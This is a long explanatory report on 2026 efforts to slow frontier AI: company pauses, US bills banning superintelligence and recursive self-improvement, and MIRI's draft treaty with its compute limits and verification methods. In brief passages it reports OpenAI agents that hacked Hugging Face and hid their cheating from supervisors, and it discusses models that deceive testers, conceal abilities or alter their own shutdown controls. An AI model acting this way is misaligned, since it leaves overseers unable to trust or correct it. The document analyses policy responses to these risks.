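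A leader can also slow down by as much as its lead without falling behind. Anthropic's six-week delay shows this is possible. A company a few months ahead could perhaps delay once or twice more for that long, but it could not stop for years by itself without giving up the lead. The companies could have done more, as the critics say, but they are probably right that it would not have been enough.

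Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who works on safety standards, called the summer pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". When companies pause only after an accident and choose how long to stop, their competitors cannot rely on those pauses.

### A condition that may never be met

A company that promises to slow down only once everyone else does may never have to slow down. Amodei writes that democracies can slow only by as much as their companies lead China's. If they slow by more, he expects Chinese projects to move ahead and endanger national security. He hopes for an extra year or two, which is probably longer than this lead, so most of the benefit depends on an agreement with China.

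Such an agreement does not look close. China has called the proposal a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. Amodei's plan gives China some reason to be suspicious, because he wants to negotiate with it on safety while keeping the export controls that limit its access to advanced chips. A Chinese official could reasonably read this as an offer to slow both sides while preserving the American lead.

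The companies reply that much of the plan can go ahead without China. Embedded evaluators need only one company's consent, and limits among American companies would at least give them time in proportion to their lead over China. Ball thinks an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to begin with, because other countries would follow. In September, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. This falls far short of a joint slowdown, but the two governments would need a channel like it before they could agree on one. Inspecting each other's data centers is a much harder problem, discussed with the draft treaty.

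A company can be sincere in setting a condition for slowing down and still give itself an easy excuse not to. One way to judge the condition is to ask what the company will do if it isn't met. If China never agrees, Anthropic plans to keep building, a little more slowly than it otherwise would. Amodei calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and says Anthropic would stop only if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Outsiders can't check that belief the way they can check a test result.

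### Pressure from investors

Anthropic listed its shares on the stock market on November 19, 11 days before Amodei published his second essay. Karpf had pointed out in September that Anthropic was preparing to tell investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. People who buy shares on that basis expect the company to sell better models soon. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, also warns in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the companies' competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

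About 40% of the value of the US stock market depends on hopes for AI, according to Axios, and about a third of American wealth is in shares. A government that enforced a long slowdown would risk a crash that hurt voters' pensions as well as the companies.

OpenAI responded by putting off its listing. Altman said in September that the company would not go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. A private company still has investors, but it does not have to explain a delay to public shareholders every quarter. Amodei argues that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh the public interest against profit.

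The Straits Times takes the gap between Anthropic's 14-day wait and the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends as a sign of investor pressure. Competition could explain it equally well, since a company has good reason to accept a shorter delay when acting alone than when its rivals must also wait. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced the delay, so investors do not seem to have minded six weeks, though nobody knows how they would react to six months.

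## The US bills to ban superintelligence and self-improving AI

On September 23, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate). It would ban superintelligence permanently and halt work on the most advanced AI until a new federal department issues safety rules. Within weeks, Representative Ro Khanna of California proposed a ban on AI that improves itself, and Casar called for a short bill on that subject alone.

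The sponsors say their bill would hold AI companies to their word. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, quotes promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause development if their models became too dangerous, and criticizes all three for not taking meaningful steps to back them up. That criticism overlooks OpenAI's two-week training pause in August, but the promises were voluntary. Casar objected that letting companies act on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

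### What the bill would ban and require

The bill defines superintelligence in two ways, as Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. The first definition covers AI that outperforms people in most fields or at most tasks that require thought. The second covers AI that could plan humanity's destruction or loss of power and carry out the plan. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, had a broader first definition that included systems that "match or exceed" people across "a broad range" of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so.

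The bill would also ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying any system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six such traits. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). Others include circumventing restrictions to hack into computers, helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving people, and modifying the system's own functions. The ban would cover models that a company uses only internally, which most of the laws and bills discussed so far restrict weakly or not at all.

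A pause would begin immediately for systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, which is also the European Union's threshold. GPT-4 had probably passed that threshold by 2023, so companies probably could not train new models even of that size. The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules.

After that, companies would need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit their plans before development and get the department's final approval before releasing a model to the public. This full licensing system goes further than the Trump administration's actions in June. The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities from models and the destruction of any superintelligence.

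People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face dissolution, the "corporate death penalty". The sponsors compare the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Reason magazine notes that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In criminal law, recklessness usually means knowing of a serious risk and going ahead anyway, so an executive who ignored a worrying test result could be guilty without meaning to build anything illegal.

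### Whether the bill already covers today's models

The first definition does not specify which humans a model has to beat. Suppose officials tested a model on 100 tasks, and it beat the average adult on 85, the average professional on 55 and the best specialist on 10. It would be a superintelligence by the first two comparisons but not by the third. The choice of tasks matters just as much, because frontier models do very well at programming and mathematics but much worse at some work that is hard to check, such as designing new AI evaluations.

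The models of late 2026 probably outperform the average adult at most tasks people do on a computer, so the summary's "match or exceed" wording could already cover them. The bill's own wording is narrower, and a court that compared the models with experts in each field could rule either way.

The second definition is closer to the danger but almost impossible to apply. No one can safely test whether a system could overthrow humanity, and a system that could might hide that ability. Prosecutors would have to prove the ability to a jury before the system used it, because the courts might not survive afterwards. This definition probably did not cover the systems of early 2026, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found too weak to cause a loss of control.

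The precursor traits make the bill so broad. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that they would outlaw AI already in use. It cites the sponsors' press release from late September, in which they said that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI", both of which are listed traits. Reason concedes that people could debate whether METR's estimated doubling of Anthropic's rate of progress counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but points out that the word "automate" has no such qualifier.

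One trait is enough to make a model illegal, even if a company's lawyer could argue that automating "the process" of research means automating all of it and that people still do an important part. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face also tried to hide their cheating from their supervisors, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Reason is probably right that the bill would outlaw the leading models of late 2026. Because the bill also bans possession, it could make criminals of people who have downloaded a capable open model.

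Sanders might accept much of this, since he says companies are already losing control of their products. But few voters who hear of a ban on superintelligence would expect it to cover software they use at work. A law that every frontier developer is breaking also lets the government choose whom to prosecute. After the disputed withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June, companies would have reason to fear that a president would prosecute critics and spare allies.

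The department could let a company keep a model after removing its dangerous abilities. Removing the ability to hack may not be practical, because a model that can find and repair software flaws has most of the skills needed to exploit them.

### Whether a narrower definition would act in time

Congress could ban only systems that outperform the best experts at nearly all cognitive tasks, which is close to what researchers usually mean by superintelligence. Today's models would clearly be legal. But a developer would find out that it had broken the law only by testing a finished system, after the danger already existed. A model that could deceive its testers might never appear to meet the definition.

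A lower, measurable limit would take effect sooner. For example, Congress could ban models with a time horizon of 2,000 hours or more, about a year of full-time work. If horizons start at 27 hours and keep doubling every 3.6 months, models will reach that limit in about 22 months. If the measurements are off by a factor of 2.3, the date moves by about four months in either direction. Legislators would have to pass the ban and set up its enforcement within roughly one two-year Congress. The limit would also be a crude guide to danger, because METR's tasks are mostly about software and do not measure whether a model would try to escape or could survive if it did.

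Congress could keep the broad list of traits but change what happens when a model has one. The developer would have to notify officials and stop using the model until officials had assessed it, and would commit a crime only by continuing without permission. Stan reports that a summary of the Sanders–Casar bill describes a model's ability to modify its own functions as a warning sign, which suits this approach better than an automatic ban. Officials would still need enough experts to assess models quickly, or the review would become a ban in practice.

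### The proposals by Khanna and Casar

*'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act* (Stan, 2026) describes a bill that Khanna summarised for CNBC in late September and planned to introduce. It would ban recursive self-improvement and any model that, without human involvement, alters its main goals or the controls that contain it or shut it down. The ban would last until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity.

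That agency would license the training and deployment of models. Independent auditors would work inside every frontier company and report directly to the agency, and the companies would need extensive liability insurance. Employees who disabled safeguards, activity logs or shutdown systems would face criminal penalties. Khanna said he based the bill on talks with safety organisations, including METR and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rather than on what AI executives wanted.

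Casar's proposal is much smaller. On November 6, the day after METR published its estimate, he posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) on X. In an interview released on November 11, he said that a "skinny bill" on RSI would be a priority in the new Congress and might win some Republican support. When asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to the bill he had introduced with Sanders. According to Reason, that bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it.

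| | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Human Control Over AI Act | Casar's "skinny bill" |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it bans | Superintelligence and any system with a precursor trait | Models that recursively self-improve or change their own goals or controls | Uncontrolled recursive self-improvement |
| How long | Permanently, with a temporary pause on other advanced AI | Until safeguards exist and an agency approves | Until people have better control |
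| Enforcement | New Cabinet department | New agency, with auditors inside companies | Undecided |
| Progress by early December 2026 | Introduced in September | Summary given to the press in September | Idea announced in November |

### Why it may be easier to ban a process

A company may not know how capable its model is, but it can tell whether AI agents choose experiments, write the training code and start training runs. Investigators can look for evidence of this in computer logs and ask employees about it, even if the model behaves differently during tests.

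A ban on self-improvement would also take less away from the public. Companies could keep selling their existing models, and hospitals and businesses could keep using them. The ban would directly restrict only a handful of developers, and Congress could assign it to an existing agency instead of creating a Cabinet department. These differences make Casar's hope for Republican votes plausible, though the developers would still lobby hard against losing their fastest way to improve their products.

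Congress has passed a very short ban on a process before. Since 2015, it has used a clause in spending laws to stop the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering trials that would create babies from genetically modified embryos. The clause works because researchers already need the FDA's permission for such trials. AI companies don't need permission to train a model, so a short bill banning self-improvement would have to create a way to enforce the ban.

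The ban would also fill a gap in the FRONTIER Act, because officials would not have to show that a disaster was imminent before stopping a company from letting each model design the next one.

### How companies could evade the ban

The main difficulty is deciding how much AI assistance to allow in AI research. Programmers have used automatic tools for decades, and Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code. A ban on all AI assistance would force companies to give up ordinary tools. If the ban covered only research with no human involvement, it would be easy to avoid, because a company could have an employee approve whatever the agents proposed. If agents proposed 10,000 experiments a day and ten people approved them during an eight-hour shift, each person would have less than 30 seconds per experiment.

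Khanna's proposed ban on changes that models make "on their own" may have this weakness. A company could also describe its research as ordinary software maintenance, split one large experiment into many small ones, or move the work to a foreign subsidiary.

A limit on computing would be harder to get around than a required signature. Officials could cap the share of a company's research computing that agents may use for experiments no person has designed. Auditors inside the company could compare the company's logs with its electricity use and interview the researchers. Khanna's penalties for disabling logs would help protect the logs as evidence.

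Making Anthropic's 14-day wait compulsory would be even simpler. Inspectors could enforce the rule by checking two dates, provided the law specified which models it covered. The rule would slow self-improvement rather than prevent it, but Congress could lengthen the wait as models improved.

The reward for breaking the law would grow as models improved, however the law was worded. The Future of Life Institute writes in *are we close to an intelligence explosion* that a company whose model outperformed its best researchers would have "a tremendous incentive" to automate its own research. A fine of a few million dollars would not deter a company that expected a lead worth hundreds of billions. Prison terms for executives might deter it, if investigators were likely to discover the violation.

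Even a perfectly enforced ban would mostly delay superintelligence. If progress returned to its older rate, with time horizons doubling every seven months, models would reach a time horizon of 2,000 hours in about 43 months instead of 22. People could still build a superintelligence through their own research and more computing power. The ban would also do little to stop terrorists from using existing models to design a pathogen.

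### The objection that China would take the lead

Some supporters of strong regulation oppose a ban that only the United States adopts. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies, asked the Senate for an AI agency in 2023. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, says he could accept a temporary pause, perhaps even for several years, but thinks a permanent unilateral ban goes too far. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders can’t and won’t stop AI development, and that’s good*, written about an earlier Sanders proposal, opposes any halt, arguing that China is not slowing down, so the United States should not either.

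If a halt outlasted the American lead, Chinese developers would be building the most capable models, and Congress could not regulate those developers. They might take longer to overtake American models than they would now, because they could no longer train their systems on the answers of new American models. But a delay of months or a few years would not be enough on its own, because a permanent ban has to work for decades.

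The bill partly addresses this objection by directing the new department to work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence worldwide. It also calls for export controls to stop other countries from building it. Sanders urged Trump to raise the subject with President Xi Jinping, who visited Washington the week the bill appeared. The domestic ban would take effect even without an agreement with China.

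Congress could instead make the permanent ban conditional on China accepting an equivalent limit that inspectors could verify. Some company heads have said they would support similar conditions. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, notes that Hassabis said he would back a pause if other countries and companies also paused, and Amodei supported trying to slow down on similar terms. A conditional ban would hold them to those statements, but it might never take effect because each government could wait for the other to move first.

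Export controls could make such an agreement harder to reach. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* argues that the more China expects the United States to hold it back in the long run, the less reason it has to make a deal. LawAI recommends offering to lift the controls in return for limits on AI development. LawAI is criticizing Amodei, who wants a deal with China to include a speed limit on self-improvement. The criticism also applies to Sanders, but less strongly, because his bill would stop American companies too, so Chinese officials would have less reason to suspect that the United States was trying to stay ahead.

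### Lost benefits and the length of the pause

Critics of strict rules also point to the cures and economic growth that AI might bring. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he too was excited about possible "medical breakthroughs". Researchers could keep training specialised medical models below the threshold, but the bill might still cover some of them because they have precursor traits. A system that designs new proteins for medicine, for example, may also help someone design a toxin.

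The pause's downsides depend heavily on how long it lasts, which nobody can predict from the bill. The Department of Homeland Security opened in January 2003, two months after President Bush signed the law creating it, but it mainly took over existing agencies and their employees. A Department of AI would have to hire experts whom companies pay far more, and major federal rules often take more than a year to write. If the Senate refused to confirm the department's leaders, the department might never be fully staffed, and the pause would become indefinite. A president who disliked the pause could end it early by filling the jobs and issuing weak rules.

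Suppose the pause lasted three years, cost $310 billion a year, and delayed medical advances that would have prevented 1% of American deaths. At official US values, it would break even if it lowered the probability of extinction by about 0.046 percentage points, which is less than a hundredth of AI researchers' median estimate of the risk. But if the ban on precursor traits also took current models off the market, businesses that depend on them would lose much more, and the pause would have to reduce the risk by more to break even.

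### Support and prospects

Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that "we shouldn't be playing such games" with a technology that could turn out extremely well or extremely badly. Swante Scholz, who writes software at Google DeepMind, spoke only for himself and said the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Both statements appear in ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026).

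Other safety advocates withheld their support. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that the sponsors deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously, but that "a more measured approach is necessary to get this right". He may still favor strict rules, since he had earlier urged Trump and Xi to reach an "enforceable, verifiable" deal on AI.

On September 3, the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced a much milder one. Their Stop Rogue AI Act would have a federal standards agency publish guidelines for using AI agents safely. Common Dreams points out that the guidelines would be voluntary. Gottheimer had called for mandatory rules a month earlier, and he may have dropped that demand because he expected it would keep him from getting a Republican co-sponsor.

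Sanders has found some common ground with the populist right. In September he attended a conference on AI alongside Republicans, including the former White House adviser Steve Bannon, who, like Sanders, opposes data centers. But agreeing that AI is dangerous is much easier than agreeing on a new Cabinet department, and both of the bill's lead sponsors are progressives. Also in September, Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

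The Associated Press gave the bill "long odds" in the Republican-controlled Congress, in the report ABC News carried. It had not become law by early December, when Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech and again urged a pause and a ban, according to Newsweek. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January.

Democrats will then control both chambers and could give a new version hearings and a vote. They would still need some Republican votes in the Senate and, most likely, Trump's signature. A short bill against self-improvement has a better chance of becoming law than a permanent ban enforced by a new department, but its sponsors first have to write the definition that the September bill left out.

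## A draft treaty to halt the development of superintelligence

In November 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta, published a draft treaty meant to stop the development of superintelligence in every country. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

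The treaty would begin with the United States and China and then draw in nearly every other country. It would halt progress towards superintelligence until researchers knew how to build it safely, which could take decades. People could keep using existing models, and companies could still develop specialised AI for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars. The drafters do not expect governments to adopt the treaty soon, but they want a text ready to negotiate over if leaders become alarmed.

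### Limits on training

The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. This definition is as hard to test for as the similar one in the Sanders–Casar bill, so the treaty would presume that anyone who trains a model beyond the treaty's computing limits without permission is trying to build a superintelligence. The treaty limits computing because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

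| Activity | Rule | Reason for the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10^24 operations | Ban | Slightly below the best models of August 2025, which leaves a margin for better algorithms |
| Further training of a model from before the treaty with more than 10^23 operations | Ban | Many powerful models are already public, so governments cannot stop their use but can stop large upgrades |
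| Training with more than 10^22 operations | Prior approval and monitoring | Models of this size have seemed harmless, and hobbyists would not reach it by accident |
| Owning a cluster of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent | Only in a declared, monitored facility | Sixteen chips would need two years to reach 10^24 operations, and few individuals own so many |

The H100 is an Nvidia chip widely used to train AI, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The treaty would ban new models starting at a tenth of the European Union's computing threshold and a hundredth of the threshold in the American state laws. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about three times as much computing as the treaty would allow.

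Developers who wanted to train a model using between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would have to submit their code and data in advance and use only techniques on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to agree in writing.

A new international agency, the Coalition Technical Body, would run the system. In an emergency, its director could change a threshold immediately for 30 days, after which the United States and China would both have to approve the change. No law or bill discussed so far could tighten its limits as quickly.

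### Limits on chips and research

Each member would have 120 days to find all its clusters above the limit, bring them into declared facilities and give the agency a register of them. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centers could stay where they are. The agency would track every new AI chip from the factory to its destination.

The chip supply chain makes the treaty more practical than it sounds. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced machines for printing them. Taiwan's disputed status would complicate membership, but Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the treaty behind them, and the drafters suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

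A limit on computing would not work for long without limits on research. The drafters cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, after a little over four years, a model trained with 10^22 operations would match one that took 10^24 at the start. To keep the limit effective, governments would eventually have to monitor home computers, which the drafters consider wrong even if it were possible. A single invention can also save years. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing required to about a seventh.

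The treaty would therefore restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train. The restrictions would also cover more efficient AI chips and ways of spreading training across many small sites. Members could not let anyone fund, publish or teach research in the prohibited category. In the United States, such a ban would face a serious challenge under the First Amendment. The government tried in 1979 to stop a magazine from publishing the design of the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

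To enforce these limits, officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The drafters estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that only a few hundred people are critical to frontier development. A small team trying a new approach on ordinary computers would be much harder to find. The estimate also assumes that people do the research, but AI agents are doing more and more of it.

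### How countries would check on each other

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys ways one government could catch another cheating. Scher also helped draft the treaty, so the survey is not an independent test of it. Checking a ban on large training runs would take four steps.

1. **Find the chips.** Inspectors can already visit data centers, count chips and install cameras, if governments let them in. Chips could also prove their location remotely by how quickly they answer servers around the world. But someone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location, so this needs chips that are harder to tamper with.
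2. **Rule out harmless chips.** Inspectors could ignore types of chip that are unsuitable for AI, and perhaps very small clusters. Small clusters become harder to ignore as developers get better at training one model across many sites.
3. **Check what the remaining chips do.** Owners would keep a log of their work, and inspectors would repeat samples of it. They would need a data center that both sides trusted not to leak secrets.
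4. **Count the remaining hours.** The owner would have to show that the chips had too little unexplained time left for a forbidden training run.

The treaty's low threshold makes the last step very demanding. Under the drafters' assumptions about chip performance, a run of 10^24 operations takes about 280,000 chip-hours. A data center with 10,000 H100s provides 87.6 million chip-hours a year, so inspectors would have to account for more than 99.6% of them to rule out a single violation.

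Scher and Thiergart see more promise in slowing the connections between chips. Chips need to exchange far more data when training a model together than when answering users' questions. Engineers could give a group of 128 chips fast connections to one another but only a slow connection to the outside. The group could then serve customers but could not usefully join a larger training run. This would take only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not need to see the company's code.

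Another method is to attach a secure processor to each chip that would resist tampering and record what the chip was doing. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Countries might also want to check the results of each other's safety tests. Protected areas on chips could let them run an agreed test without revealing the model, but current versions may not withstand attacks by a foreign intelligence agency. Even a secure test would be of limited use until researchers get better at testing for dangerous abilities.

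Most methods in the survey need years of research. Scher and Thiergart still think countries could verify many agreements soon, because inspectors inside data centers can often make up for missing technology. They reach that conclusion by assuming that governments are strongly committed to cooperation. A government with doubts about the treaty would probably resist foreign inspectors most at its military and intelligence sites, where it could also most easily hide a violation. MIRI's treaty would cover those sites but allow less intrusive checks there.

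#### Secret data centers

Inspectors also have to find undeclared chips. The drafters think intelligence agencies could easily find a data center with 100,000 H100s and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be quite hard to find. At 2025 prices, 1,000 H100s cost about $31 million. That many chips could complete a run of 10^24 operations in 12 days, but would need more than three years for 10^26. A secret project on the scale of a frontier company would therefore be much easier to catch under the treaty than one slightly over the limit.

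Members would offer asylum to whistleblowers and could request inspections of suspicious sites within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. But the United States and China would both have to approve each inspection, so either could block one on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the drafters used as a model, lets an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote to stop it. MIRI's treaty would be stronger if the United States and China could each order a fixed number of inspections of the other without its consent.

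### Comparison with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

The drafters borrow heavily from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970 and has 191 members. It let the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them if they promised to negotiate disarmament. The other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons. They could still use nuclear power, as long as the International Atomic Energy Agency could check that they were not diverting material to bombs.

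In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today, probably in part because of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). But India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons and never joined the treaty, and North Korea withdrew before its first test in 2006. Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while it was a member, and inspectors learned how large the programme was only after the 1991 Gulf War.

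The NPT is a useful model for controlling chips. Advanced chips, like enriched uranium and plutonium, are scarce and difficult to make, so officials can track them through a small number of factories. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared facilities and has over 1,400 surveillance cameras, which shows that many governments will accept foreign monitoring of sensitive sites. MIRI's treaty also copies the NPT's main incentive. Members could buy and operate AI chips under supervision but would refuse to sell any to non-members.

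The main technical difference between controlling AI and controlling nuclear weapons is that AI algorithms keep improving. Nuclear inspectors treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and that amount doesn't shrink much each year. If it fell as fast as the computing needed for a given level of AI ability, 100 grams would be enough after four years. People can also copy a stolen model in minutes, which they cannot do with plutonium.

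AI also differs from nuclear weapons commercially. Governments built nuclear weapons and did not sell them to the public, and a country could give them up without giving up nuclear power. Private companies build frontier models and earn money from the general abilities that the treaty would freeze. Their investors and customers would lobby against it. If the US government seized chips to enforce the treaty, it would also have to compensate the owners.

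The NPT mostly required countries without nuclear weapons not to get them. MIRI's treaty would require the two leading countries in AI to stop first, a much greater sacrifice for the governments whose consent matters most. Diplomats negotiated the NPT after Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what nuclear weapons could do, while no comparable disaster has shown what superintelligence could do. The NPT has also remained in force despite several failures, but a single failure would end MIRI's treaty if its drafters are right about the danger.

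### Objections to a worldwide halt

#### Concentration of power

The United States and China would be the only initial members of the treaty's Executive Council, and together they could amend the treaty without any other country's consent. A Brazilian university that wanted to train a model with slightly more than 10^22 operations, which would take 16 chips about a week, would need approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector. The agency could exempt safe kinds of research, and the council could admit more members, but Brazil could not force either to do so.

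Governments could also use the monitoring of researchers and data centers against their own citizens. The drafters concede this but expect less authoritarianism with the treaty than without it, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might give one to ten people unrivalled power. To limit abuse, they propose defining officials' powers narrowly, publishing more about how officials use them, and requiring several countries to share control. Their argument is strong if superintelligence is a few years away, but weaker if it is many decades away, because people would then live under the monitoring long before the danger was close.

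#### Enforcement and war

Members that found a violation would normally begin with sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the United Nations (UN) Security Council. As a last resort, the treaty would let them sabotage AI projects by hacking, seize chips or bomb data centers. It would allow these measures against both members and non-members, and members would promise not to retaliate.

A country outside the treaty would not have agreed to its rules. The drafters justify using force against such a country as self-defence, but many international lawyers would reject that argument unless an armed attack had happened or was about to happen. The precedents the drafters cite include a cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme, the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and air strikes on Iran in 2025, but neither country had nuclear weapons. If Russia refused to join, bombing a Russian data center could start a nuclear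 war, so Russia might not believe a threat to do it.

The drafters reply that leaders who understood superintelligence would be willing to use limited force, and that a clear warning would make force less likely to be needed. That is plausible for a small country with a hidden cluster, but it would not work well between the United States and China, since either could block a formal finding that it had broken the treaty. Each would keep the agreement mainly because it feared the other would start racing again. An unrestricted race could also lead to war if one country thought the other was about to gain a decisive military advantage.

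#### A sudden jump after the halt

Another worry is that progress would build up during a halt and arrive all at once when it ended. Suppose a treaty banned large training runs for three years but restricted nothing else. If every year the number of chips doubled and algorithms became three times as efficient, developers would end the ban with 8 times the hardware and 27 times the efficiency. They could immediately train a model with the equivalent of 216 times as much computing as before the ban, and safety researchers would have no chance to study the models in between.

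The restrictions on research in MIRI's treaty would prevent much of this. The council could also limit how many AI chips factories make each year. Chips last only a few years, so a limit would eventually stop the total from growing. But the limit is optional, and companies would want more chips to run existing models. A country that broke the treaty could also use the chips it already had. If governments destroyed existing chips and production lines, a cheater might need a decade or more to rebuild. The drafters considered this but decided the world would lose too much useful AI.

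The drafters leave open when the halt should end. They suggest waiting until researchers have solved problems in alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend) for several years in a row and agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse. An internationally monitored project could then continue carefully, which would avoid a new race when the halt ended. Because the United States and China would both have to agree to lift the halt, it could last long after the danger had passed.

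#### Lost benefits

If the halt lasted 20 years and more capable AI would have prevented 10% of American deaths in that time, the halt would cause about 6 million American deaths, or 1.8% of the population. To save as many American lives as were lost, it would have to lower the probability of extinction by 1.8 percentage points. The drafters use a 10% risk as their example, and removing a fifth of that would be enough. If the risk is only 1%, even a perfect halt would fail this test unless people in other countries had less to gain from AI or the lives saved included future generations. Counting lost economic growth would further raise the required reduction in risk.

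A shorter halt would be less of a burden. The drafters think five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they want a treaty that can last longer because nobody knows how hard alignment is. Some companies hope AI will do the alignment research, which could make a long halt unnecessary, but the drafters think early systems might not be good enough to solve the problem and more capable ones might be too dangerous to rely on. Safety researchers could keep studying existing models during a halt, but they would not see the new problems that appear in more capable ones.

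### A path in stages

Governments are unlikely to accept all of this at once, so an appendix to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* outlines one possible route that starts with much smaller steps.

In the first stage, the American and Chinese leaders would jointly rule out some uses of AI. They would promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. Their governments would also begin tracking chips and fund research on verification. In the second stage, officials would set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems, and give notice of very large training runs. Later stages would build up to the full treaty.

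Arms control has often developed gradually. The 1963 test ban left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. The drafters suggest that countries could similarly declare data centers with more than 100,000 H100s first and smaller ones later. The early stages would be useful even if no treaty followed, because a government must know where the chips are to enforce almost any strict limit.

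A gradual approach may be too slow, though. START, the American–Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, took nine years of intermittent negotiation. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, there would be 30 doublings in nine years. Progress may not continue at that rate, but a much smaller change could undermine the draft.

In August 2025, the drafters thought it was not clear that existing models could do much to speed up the creation of superintelligence, so inspectors could focus on stopping new training. METR has since tentatively attributed most of the acceleration at Anthropic to AI. If METR is right, inspectors would also have to check what existing models are working on. The drafters expected this to be much harder and warned that it might become impossible if governments waited too long.

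### What governments said and agreed in 2026

Before the UN General Assembly in September 2026, the leaders of more than 20 countries, most of them European, called for binding safety measures for advanced AI. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* that the United States and China did not join them. A treaty without those two countries would leave out most frontier developers.

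In his September 22 speech, President Trump rejected a "globalist scheme" to control AI and compared people who fear extinction from AI to those who had warned about global warming. He said he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution". Earlier that month he had called the existential threat a "hoax". France organised a Security Council session for September 23 on malicious use and loss of control of AI, where Yoshua Bengio and several company heads were due to speak. The United States and China can each veto any binding resolution there.

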